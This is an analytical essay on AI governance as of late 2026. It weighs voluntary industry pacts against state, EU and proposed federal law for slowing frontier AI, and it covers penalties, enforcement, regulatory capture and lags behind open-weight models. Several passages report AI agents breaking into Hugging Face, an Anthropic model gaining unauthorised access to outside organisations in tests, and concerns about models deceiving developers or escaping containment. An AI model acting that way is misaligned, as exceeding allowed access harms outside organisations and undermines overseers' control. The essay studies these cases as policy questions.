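Those who consider pacts valid in their own right start from the freedom not to do something dangerous. Scientists may agree among themselves not to run an experiment, and nobody thinks they need a law to do so. Such a pact could continue after a law passed, because the law would set a minimum and the companies could keep to a stricter standard. It could also protect people whom a legislature ignores. In the example above, Congress would allow a model that leaves the world $40 billion worse off, and a pact to withhold it would prevent that loss. But nothing guarantees that companies would give foreigners more weight than Congress does.

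Both sides can accept a pact in which two companies hold back while three others carry on, since customers still have a choice and nobody outside the pact has to obey it. But such a pact would do little to slow AI. Each company that joins makes the pact more effective and also makes it look more like a law that nobody voted for. The two sides therefore disagree most about a pact that every frontier developer has joined, which is the kind that would work best.

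## What existing and proposed law can compel

The case for putting law first depends on having a law that can do what a pact would do. As of December 2026, three American states and the European Union have passed laws aimed at developers of the most capable models. These laws mostly require companies to publish documents and report accidents. Only the EU law allows a regulator to take a dangerous model off the market, and none of them allows anyone to limit how fast AI advances.

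### Who has to do what

The three state laws share their main definitions. Their strictest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU presumes that a model trained using more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold, poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk serious enough to affect the European market as a whole. The European Commission is reviewing the EU threshold.

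| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Mainly large frontier developers | Mainly large frontier developers | Mainly large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Test models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |
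| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; a new state office for filings | Attorney general; the emergency management agency for filings | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
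| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Starts on 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Power to stop a model | None | Only over missing paperwork | Only over missing paperwork | The Commission can have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

### Duties to disclose

None of the state laws sets a level of danger that a model may not exceed. Under California's act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), each company must publish and follow a safety framework, in which it decides which capabilities would be too dangerous and how it will respond. If a company has promised in its framework to pause when a model reaches a certain capability but continues, the attorney general can sue.

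The act gives some legal force to promises that rivals could not have enforced. A company can still drop a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to stop training, but it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Because the act punishes companies for breaking promises but not for leaving them out, a cautious lawyer might advise promising less.

California's duty to report incidents is narrow. A "critical safety incident" usually involves death, injury or catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage). It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents don't seem to have injured anyone when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so California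 law may not have required the company to report the break-in.

Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries may be the most useful disclosure. They cover the models that release conditions miss, but they are confidential, so a company can't use them to check whether its rivals are racing. California and Illinois also forbid developers to punish safety staff who report violations, and an insider may be the most likely to reveal a secret training run.

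*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls Illinois's audit requirement a significant step beyond California and New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor's fee from depending on the result and bars either party from having a financial interest in the other. This might rule out Accenture as Anthropic's auditor, because both companies are putting money into their evaluation partnership. However, the auditor checks whether the company has followed the act and its own framework, and doesn't have to decide whether its models are safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

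### Powers to stop

Under acts in New York and Illinois, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state from January 2027 without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement's listed contents are only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Neither act expressly allows officials to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that doesn't file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any unpaid fees.

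New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill in June 2025. It would have banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The governor negotiated amendments and signed them in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), omits the ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the largest penalties fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

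California's legislators also retreated. Earlier proposals would have required a "kill switch" and outside audits, according to Steptoe, but SB 53 left out both. The proposals the state unveiled in November 2026 would bring back emergency shutdowns.

The European Commission already has the power to stop AI models. If it suspected that a model on sale in Europe could break into hospital networks, it would normally take other steps before using that power.

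1. The AI Office discusses the problem with the developer. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues a first tool of choice.
2. If talking doesn't settle the matter, the Office formally requests information, and then access to the model so that it can run its own tests.
3. If the tests raise a serious concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This power comes from the European Commission's *Article 93*.
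4. The developer can offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding.
5. If the developer ignores the request, the Commission can fine it up to the maximum, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A recall would remove the model from the European market, but the developer could still use it internally to build the next one. The Commission might argue that it can also order a pause in development. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, including those that "may stem from the development" of a model, and a pause is one way to reduce them. The Commission doesn't seem to have made this argument yet. A speed limit would be even harder to justify, because the Commission acts against particular models it has reason to worry about, and a speed limit would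 also restrict safe ones.

The binding commitments could help companies that want to restrain themselves. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares them to settlements in EU competition cases, in which a company promises to change its behaviour without a formal finding against it. If Anthropic offered to pause after a certain test result, and the Commission accepted, its obligation would be to the regulator, not to its rivals. Other developers could make similar offers, but they would have to decide separately, because agreeing in advance would raise the usual antitrust problems.

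The US government has stopped models too, but through export controls and not a law written for AI safety.

### When a fine is cheaper than compliance

Suppose a company gains $50 million by skipping a required safety step, and the authorities have a 50% chance of catching it. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The table uses the largest fine each law allows and assumes the company's worldwide turnover is $50 billion.

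| Law | Largest fine | Expected penalty | Average result of skipping the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $0.5 million | Gain of $49.5 million |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | Gain of $48.5 million |
| New York's original bill, first violation | $10 million | $5 million | Gain of $45 million |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | $750 million | Loss of $700 million |

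In California, skipping the step would be profitable even if the state caught the company every time. The attorney general could seek a larger penalty by counting each failure as a separate violation, but the expected penalty would reach $50 million only with 100 violations.

If the Commission imposes the maximum EU fine, skipping the step is unprofitable when the chance of getting caught is more than one in thirty. But the Commission may fine a company less than the maximum. If the chance of getting caught is one in two, the fine would have to be at least $100 million, a fifteenth of the maximum, to remove the expected profit.

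But the gain from racing could be far more than $50 million. If this company had an even chance of being fined, the EU's largest fine for it would deter only gains of up to $750 million. Anthropic expects to go public at more than $2 trillion, so a shortcut that raised its value by 0.04% would be worth more than $750 million.

A recall might deter a company more than a fine does. If this company made a fifth of its sales in Europe and had no older model to offer there, a three-month recall would cost it about $2.5 billion in revenue.

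### Enforcement so far

The New York and Illinois laws aren't in force yet. California's has been in force for eleven months, but outsiders can see little of its effect. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027.

The EU has been more visible. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office had also launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

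In September, a Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers "to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The Commission is looking into two incidents from the summer: the break-in at Hugging Face, and tests in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has said that the first requests to leading developers cover, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models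 can't escape.

On 6 December, officials were still assessing the companies' answers. Formal probes could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). More than four months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, the Commission doesn't seem to have issued any fines or orders. That is not slow for a regulator with new powers, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models in the meantime.

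The Commission may also lack the authority to act on these incidents. Lawyers told Euronews that the AI Act exempts research, which would exclude testing from its scope. If they are right, the act, like a release condition, does not cover models kept inside the company.

The Commission could reply that the duty to reduce systemic risks expressly covers development. It may also have a stronger case over Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved. Sol was the company's flagship, so the exemption might not apply if it was already on sale in Europe. Cornelißen notes that the Commission wouldn't say which versions were available there.

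Agence Europe reports that some members of the European Parliament consider the EU's rules inadequate for models such as Claude Mythos. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes civil society groups pressing EU leaders to support full enforcement of the existing rules.

### Staff and access

A regulator needs people who understand the models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that uses the EU's new powers. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. METR has six people inside Anthropic. If the AI Office sent a team of that size to each of the five frontier developers, it would use 30 of the unit's 36 people.

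New York and Illinois will charge large developers the cost of administering their AI laws. This funding is more secure than voluntary contributions to an industry body, because a developer can't withdraw its share when it dislikes a decision.

The regulator also needs to see models before release. None of the three states gives officials the right to test models. A developer can publish its report on the day it releases a model, so the state may learn of a danger at the same time as customers. In the EU, a developer must tell the Commission once it knows that a model it is building belongs to the most capable class, and the AI Office can demand access to models for evaluation. But the research exemption makes it unclear how much the AI Office could test before a model goes on sale.

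Even an evaluator with full access may do little to restrain companies if it can't block a release. The federal agency that OpenAI has proposed would have this weakness. In the payoff table, a company still gets 5 by racing while its rival holds back, unless a bad report harms it. A public report might do so, because customers could leave and an injured person's lawyer could show that the company had ignored a warning. A company close to taking the lead might accept that risk, and a confidential report would hardly worry it.

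A power to block also needs a rule for tests that run late. If a missed deadline lets the company go ahead, as OpenAI proposes, an understaffed agency would effectively approve models by falling behind. If the company must wait instead, staff shortages would delay safe models too, and the agency would face pressure to cut its tests short.

### Keeping up and staying in force

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Anthropic reports that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow more than 20-fold between the two dates, so the law could be out of date before it takes effect.

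Some of the laws provide for updates. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the act's definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, which should be faster, though it probably couldn't give itself the power to stop a model. Updates will matter because all four laws define their main targets partly by the computing power used in training, which misses gains from letting a model run longer.

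A president can issue an executive order faster than a legislature can pass a statute, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs and their safety test results to the federal government. The order applied to training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that the states now use. Because Congress had never voted on these reporting rules, President Trump could revoke the order alone, and he did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

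State laws don't depend on who is president, but the federal government can still limit them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that in December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and California's act expressly doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

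A statute can also go unenforced. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, so a newly elected one with other priorities could bring no cases. The EU AI Act is probably the hardest of the four laws to repeal, because both the European Parliament and the governments of the member states would have to agree. They did agree to amend it in 2026.

### Where law does better than a pact

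Unlike a private agreement, a law can bind companies that don't want to cooperate. SpaceXAI never signed the 2023 White House commitments, but if it meets the thresholds in California's act, it must publish a framework and follow it. A developer can't withdraw from a statute, and it can obey one without risking an antitrust suit. Regulators can also demand documents that a company would rather keep private, and in the EU they can fine it for sending misleading ones. Members of a pact can get the same information only from companies that have agreed to provide it.

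The state laws would do less to slow the race than a well-designed pact. A developer can comply with all three and still race as fast as it likes. A pact could require one company's failed test to stop work at the others, which none of the four laws does automatically. It could carry a fine of $20 billion, which is 20,000 times California's cap, and its members could correct a badly chosen test within weeks. Evaluators inside the companies could see unfinished models that no state official has a right to test. Some of these evaluators are already at work, but the other advantages are hypothetical. The frontier developers haven't signed such a pact, and in the US they would probably need legal permission to do so.

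## Seeking legislation without writing the rules for oneself

A company that wants a legal limit on the speed of AI progress has to ask legislators for one, and it may do so together with its competitors. But developers understand their models far better than Congress does, so a company that advises legislators can also introduce loopholes. A developer that takes its duty seriously has to ask for a law that serves the public, and do so in a way that lets outsiders check that the law would.

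### What capture is and how to show it

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. One benefit they seek is protection from new competitors. For example, the federal board that regulated American airlines had not let a new major carrier start up since 1938. Stigler also found that state weight limits for trucks in the 1930s tended to be stricter where trucks threatened the railways more.

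Companies win these favours partly because they have more reason than customers to follow the issue. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $5 each and brings five companies $100 million each. Each company can spend $10 million on lobbying and still gain $90 million, but hardly any customer would give up an afternoon to save $5.

A rule can even benefit a company that has to pay to comply with it. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy "raising rivals' costs". Suppose new tests cost every developer $30 million a year, and small rivals with a combined revenue of $200 million close because they can't afford them. If the leader wins half of that business and keeps 40% of it as profit, it gains $40 million, which is $10 million more than it pays for the tests. If the law exempts the small rivals, they stay in business and the leader loses $30 million.

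After Mattel recalled millions of toys in 2007, some because of lead paint, Congress required independent laboratories to test children's products. Small toymakers complained that they couldn't afford the tests, while the regulator let Mattel use its own laboratories. But the law also protected children from lead, so an advantage for one company doesn't prove that a rule is bad.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought that people diagnose capture too readily. They ask critics to explain what the public interest requires, in enough detail for others to dispute it. Critics should then show that the rule moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately caused much of that movement. A company's support for a rule proves none of this. For example, airlines support air traffic control, which also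 benefits passengers.

The book also describes "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens the rules that bind it. An AI company could therefore capture a law by making it either too burdensome for start-ups or too weak to restrain the company.

### The federal proposals of 2026

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June. Later that month, Amodei proposed modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, and Anthropic (2026) set out developers' obligations in its Advanced AI Framework. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* gives the framework's thresholds.

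The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains its terms. Bipartisan talks in the Senate seemed the most likely route to a law in 2026, but Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) reported in September that the participants disagreed about how far to go.

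On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Amodei's five legislative principles followed in November. The table compares all five proposals.

| Proposal | Covers | Assessor | Power to block a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint (June) | The most capable models, with no figure given | The federal testing centre, CAISI, before release; outsiders it certifies, periodically | None | Federal law overrides those on frontier safety |
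| Anthropic's framework (June) | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the company has over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | A government agency, or private evaluators it authorises | The government, if an outside assessment supports a finding of unacceptable risk | Federal law overrides them narrowly, in return for a strong national standard |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies | Private organisations that the Commerce Department licenses | The commerce secretary, on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Federal law overrides those on transparency, auditing and incident reporting |
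| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Frontier developers | Private evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves a foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | As in the FRONTIER Act, and states can't suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's principles (November) | Frontier developers | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Regulators could delay or block a release that posed a serious risk | States may go further in most areas |

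OpenAI's blueprint is the weakest on blocking. It also asks companies to report incidents "involving deployed models", which might not have covered the research prototype in the July breach. OpenAI wrote the blueprint seven weeks before the breach, so it can't have chosen that wording to avoid reporting that incident. If OpenAI still wants the same wording, that would reveal more about its motives.

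The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that a company is still developing or using only internally. The secretary could issue a provisional order on preliminary evidence for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Ignoring an order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

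The act's benchmark for adequate safety is looser. The licensed assessors would ask whether a company has reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A model with $100 billion in expected benefits could pass despite a 10% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, because the expected loss is only $50 billion.

Only Amodei's November principles include a limit on speed, a waiting period before a company can use a new model to help build the next one. Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days on its own. Anthropic is also delaying the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. It estimates a doubling time of four months, so 90 days is roughly three quarters of a doubling.

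### The quarrel over Anthropic's draft

The October draft would let the government block a model only if the danger involved a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and if the expected harm exceeded the threshold for a catastrophe in California's act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and that no other agency could suspend a model.

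The most detailed criticism came from Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. He considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft prohibits tying an evaluator's fee to the result, but a company could still hire a more lenient evaluator the following year.

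Hashim's other main objection is to the court procedure. Judges would not defer to the Commerce Department or to the evaluators. They would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft doesn't require them to consider the harm from not blocking the model. A judge who had just found an imminent catastrophic risk would hardly ignore that harm, but the wording still favours the developer.

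Calvin also thought the draft's limits on states would make it harder than it is now for a court to stop a dangerous model. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Only another act of Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim does think the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

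Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft only translated the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices. He admitted that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* as saying that the new version would make clearer that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. Cimino defended a meaningful standard of proof for blocking a model but said it should not be so high that nobody uses the power. Mowshowitz replied that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards.

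In a December post, Amodei took responsibility for the mistakes. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), which translates the post into Chinese, reports that he admitted the text overrode state law too broadly and looked too much like a finished bill. He wrote that he hadn't read it because it was not part of a serious push to pass a law. That explains the error but isn't very reassuring, since the congressional offices presumably took the text seriously.

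Amodei still defends the use of courts. In his experience, an agency that has to justify itself to a judge tends to be more rigorous, while one that can block models at its own discretion may become lax because nothing forces it to follow a disciplined procedure. He acknowledges that this looks like self-interest. His argument is plausible, but it supports the FRONTIER Act almost as well as his company's draft, because the commerce secretary would also have to defend each order in court. The two proposals differ mainly in whether the model stays available while the judge decides.

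By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the draft is at most an attempt at corrosive capture. Anthropic proposed its provisions on evaluators and blocking, which favour developers more than the FRONTIER Act's do. But some other provisions are stricter, nobody has shown that the company meant to protect itself, and the text has not become law. Anthropic also had a legitimate reason to want limits on officials, because the government had suspended two of its models in the summer under few published rules.

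### Is regulation a way to shut out competitors?

Sacks and other critics charge that Anthropic wants strict rules because it is ahead. Karpf notes that the company had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a $30 trillion potential market. A company in that position can pay for auditors and lawyers and withstand delays more easily than a challenger can. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

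The thresholds are a good test of this charge, because a law meant to eliminate start-ups would have to apply to them. The FRONTIER Act requires yearly audits only for companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years. Continuing assessment by a licensed organisation starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. If the assessment cost $100 million a year, it would add about 3% to the development budget of a company that spends $10 billion over three years. It would more than quadruple the budget of a start-up that spends $30 million a year, but the act exempts that start-up.

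A start-up that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on the model and notify the government of serious incidents, whatever its revenue. These burdens are modest compared with the cost of such a training run. As training gets cheaper, more small companies will cross the threshold, but officials could raise it. The summary gives them no power to lower it, so the act protects small companies better than it protects the public from small but dangerous models.

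The thresholds don't protect every competitor. A company that has just reached $10 billion in spending would face the same duties as the leader but have less revenue to pay for them. A waiting period could also help the leader by preventing a rival from using a sudden breakthrough to catch up. But the leader might give up more by waiting, since it has the best model to use in developing the next one. The net effect on competition is hard to predict.

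Investors' reactions offer a little evidence. If investors expected a law to shut out Anthropic's rivals, Anthropic's shares should rise when the law looks more likely. According to Parekh, they rose by about 8% in early trading after the November essay. But Anthropic also announced its own delays that day, and one morning's trading isn't enough to tell whether investors were reacting to a possible law, relief about safety, or unrelated news.

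Most large AI companies have resisted the stricter safety laws, which counts against the charge that such laws mainly protect incumbents. The charge is more convincing for particular clauses, such as one that exempts models already on the market or lets existing developers choose the assessors.

### What the companies did with their influence

A company's political spending is better evidence of what it wants than an essay it publishes. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political action committee that wants lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million that year, more than six times as much. The committee's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He gave his own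 money, so his donation doesn't settle what OpenAI wants, but it fits badly with the company's call for binding national rules. Direct federal lobbying was much smaller in 2024, when OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000.

Anthropic's donation is consistent with its public position. But legislators the company helped elect may also listen to it when they settle the details of a bill, so the donation doesn't show that Anthropic would accept details it disliked.

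California has the best record of what companies do when a strict bill might pass. In 2024 state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

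Anthropic asked legislators to amend the bill by removing the proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting the state's power to punish developers before any harm occurred. They accepted many of its requests, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

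In his December post, Amodei says he believed that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and Anthropic was not yet large. He says he spent weeks on the text, drafted alternative versions himself and tried to soften the industry's opposition. He also phoned the governor to repeat Anthropic's cautious support. He thinks safety advocates misjudged the politics and helped provoke the anti-regulation coalition that followed.

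This account comes from an interested party, but it is consistent with Anthropic's letters. It also shows why regulatory capture is hard to identify. Anthropic weakened the bill, but may have done so to help it become law. The veto suggests that the concessions failed to achieve this, though they may still have made the bill better or worse.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. Amodei says that Anthropic wanted a stronger version of California's SB 53, but that the bill's sponsor had to compromise to keep another large company neutral. If he is right, legislators have in effect given large developers a veto. Anthropic has since supported stricter rules elsewhere, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that it disagreed with other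 technology companies over one such bill.

### The price of a national standard

Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. Companies prefer a ceiling because they can follow one set of rules instead of fifty. The FRONTIER Act's supporters make the same case. Trahan, quoted in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), promised developers "a single, clear national standard".

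Earlier attempts to preempt state AI laws offered the states nothing in return. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. A later attempt to attach preemption to a defence bill also failed. The White House asked Congress for preemption again in March 2026, over the objections of state legislators, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports.

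The FRONTIER Act offers more, with audits, daily fines and emergency orders that are stronger than most of what the state laws contain. Its main drawback is that states could not later add duties on transparency, auditing or incident reporting if the federal ones proved too weak. This matters because states have so far moved faster than Congress. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock judged an earlier draft from the same sponsors to be the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws.

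Some members of Congress reportedly won't vote for a safety bill unless it preempts state law, so refusing all preemption might mean getting no law. Amodei argued in November that federal law should mainly set a minimum standard that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and also supports Amodei's view that obeying a safety law should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause.

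### A checklist for honest advocacy

1. Publish the drafts. Anthropic published its framework but circulated its bill in confidence, so the public learned about the court procedure from a leak. A company should publish any legislative text when it sends it to a congressional office, along with the amendments it wants to other people's bills.

2. Accept the rules that cost the proposer most. For Anthropic, whose models write most of its code, a long waiting period before new models can do AI research is a real sacrifice. For OpenAI, an obvious candidate is mandatory reporting of incidents with unreleased models. It is easy to support rules that mainly burden somebody else.

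3. Support independent assessors. The government should license them and be able to remove them, and developers should not be able to replace a strict one at will. A company that wants credible assessment should also accept that an assessor's warning can stop a release, at least until a judge has looked at it.

4. Do not trade safety rules for federal preemption. If Congress insists on some, it should override only state duties that the federal law replaces with something at least as strong, and only once the federal duties are in force. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write its main rules. If it overrode state laws immediately, developers could have about six months with neither set of rules fully in force.

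## Binding companies that refuse to join and models anyone can download

Until Congress passes a law, any developer can refuse to join a pact and keep developing AI at full speed. A pact that doesn't include every developer still slows AI, but only until those outside it catch up.

### How much time an incomplete pact buys

Suppose the outsiders are *L* months behind and keep up their old pace, while the members slow to a fraction *r* of theirs. Each month the outsiders make a full month's progress and the members make only *r* of a month's, so the gap shrinks by 1 − *r*. The outsiders catch up after

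*L*/(1 − *r*) months.

If *L* is 6, that takes twelve months when the members work at half speed and six months when they stop completely.

Working at half speed lasts longer than stopping but doesn't delay AI any further. If members have a six-month lead, they can work at half speed for twelve months or stop for six before outsiders catch up. Either way, the best models end up six months behind where they would have been, and the outsiders then determine how fast AI advances. So an incomplete pact can delay AI by at most *L*, the lead its members started with. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would take a lead of a year or two. Members can use up their lead only once, so they would waste it by stopping before the models are dangerous.

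Researchers have measured open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, better than any other outsiders. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached an open model's overall score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* makes similar comparisons with Epoch's own index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of that index for hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports direct tests of those skills. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

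| Estimate | What it compares | Lag, and time bought by a full stop | Time to catch up at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model | 3 months | 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall score of Amazon Ergo, the leading American one | 6 months | 12 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average overall score since January | 4 months | 8 months |
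| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skills | 4–7 months | 8–14 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking skills of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | 12–14 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 16–20 months |

The last estimate falls to 4–6 months on public benchmarks, probably partly because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. If so, the figure from private benchmarks is more trustworthy. Raschka also notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would give a pact that stops development a longer lead. But if Meta or SpaceXAI stayed out, the nearest outsider might be much closer behind than any open model.

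All this assumes that outsiders would keep their pace, but some of their progress may come from the members. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Let *c* be the share of the outsiders' progress that depends on the members and slows down with them. The gap then shrinks by only (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*) a month, and catching up takes

*L*/((1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)) months.

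If *L* is 6 and *c* is one half, a full stop lasts 12 months instead of 6, and half speed lasts 24 months instead of 12. These figures are probably optimistic, because outsiders who are six months behind can still learn from six months of existing models. They might keep their full pace until they catch up and slow down only when they have nobody left to copy. Members could make the longer durations more likely by keeping their newest models off the market.

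Distillation may transfer some skills less well than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a possible reason why Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, lagged so far behind on hacking. Presumably a model can't learn much about hacking from one that refuses to do it.

Even a short lead can be useful. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that in April their employer, Anthropic, limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), could also build complete cyberattacks by itself. Defenders therefore had about five months to fix what they had found.

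### Putting pressure on a refuser

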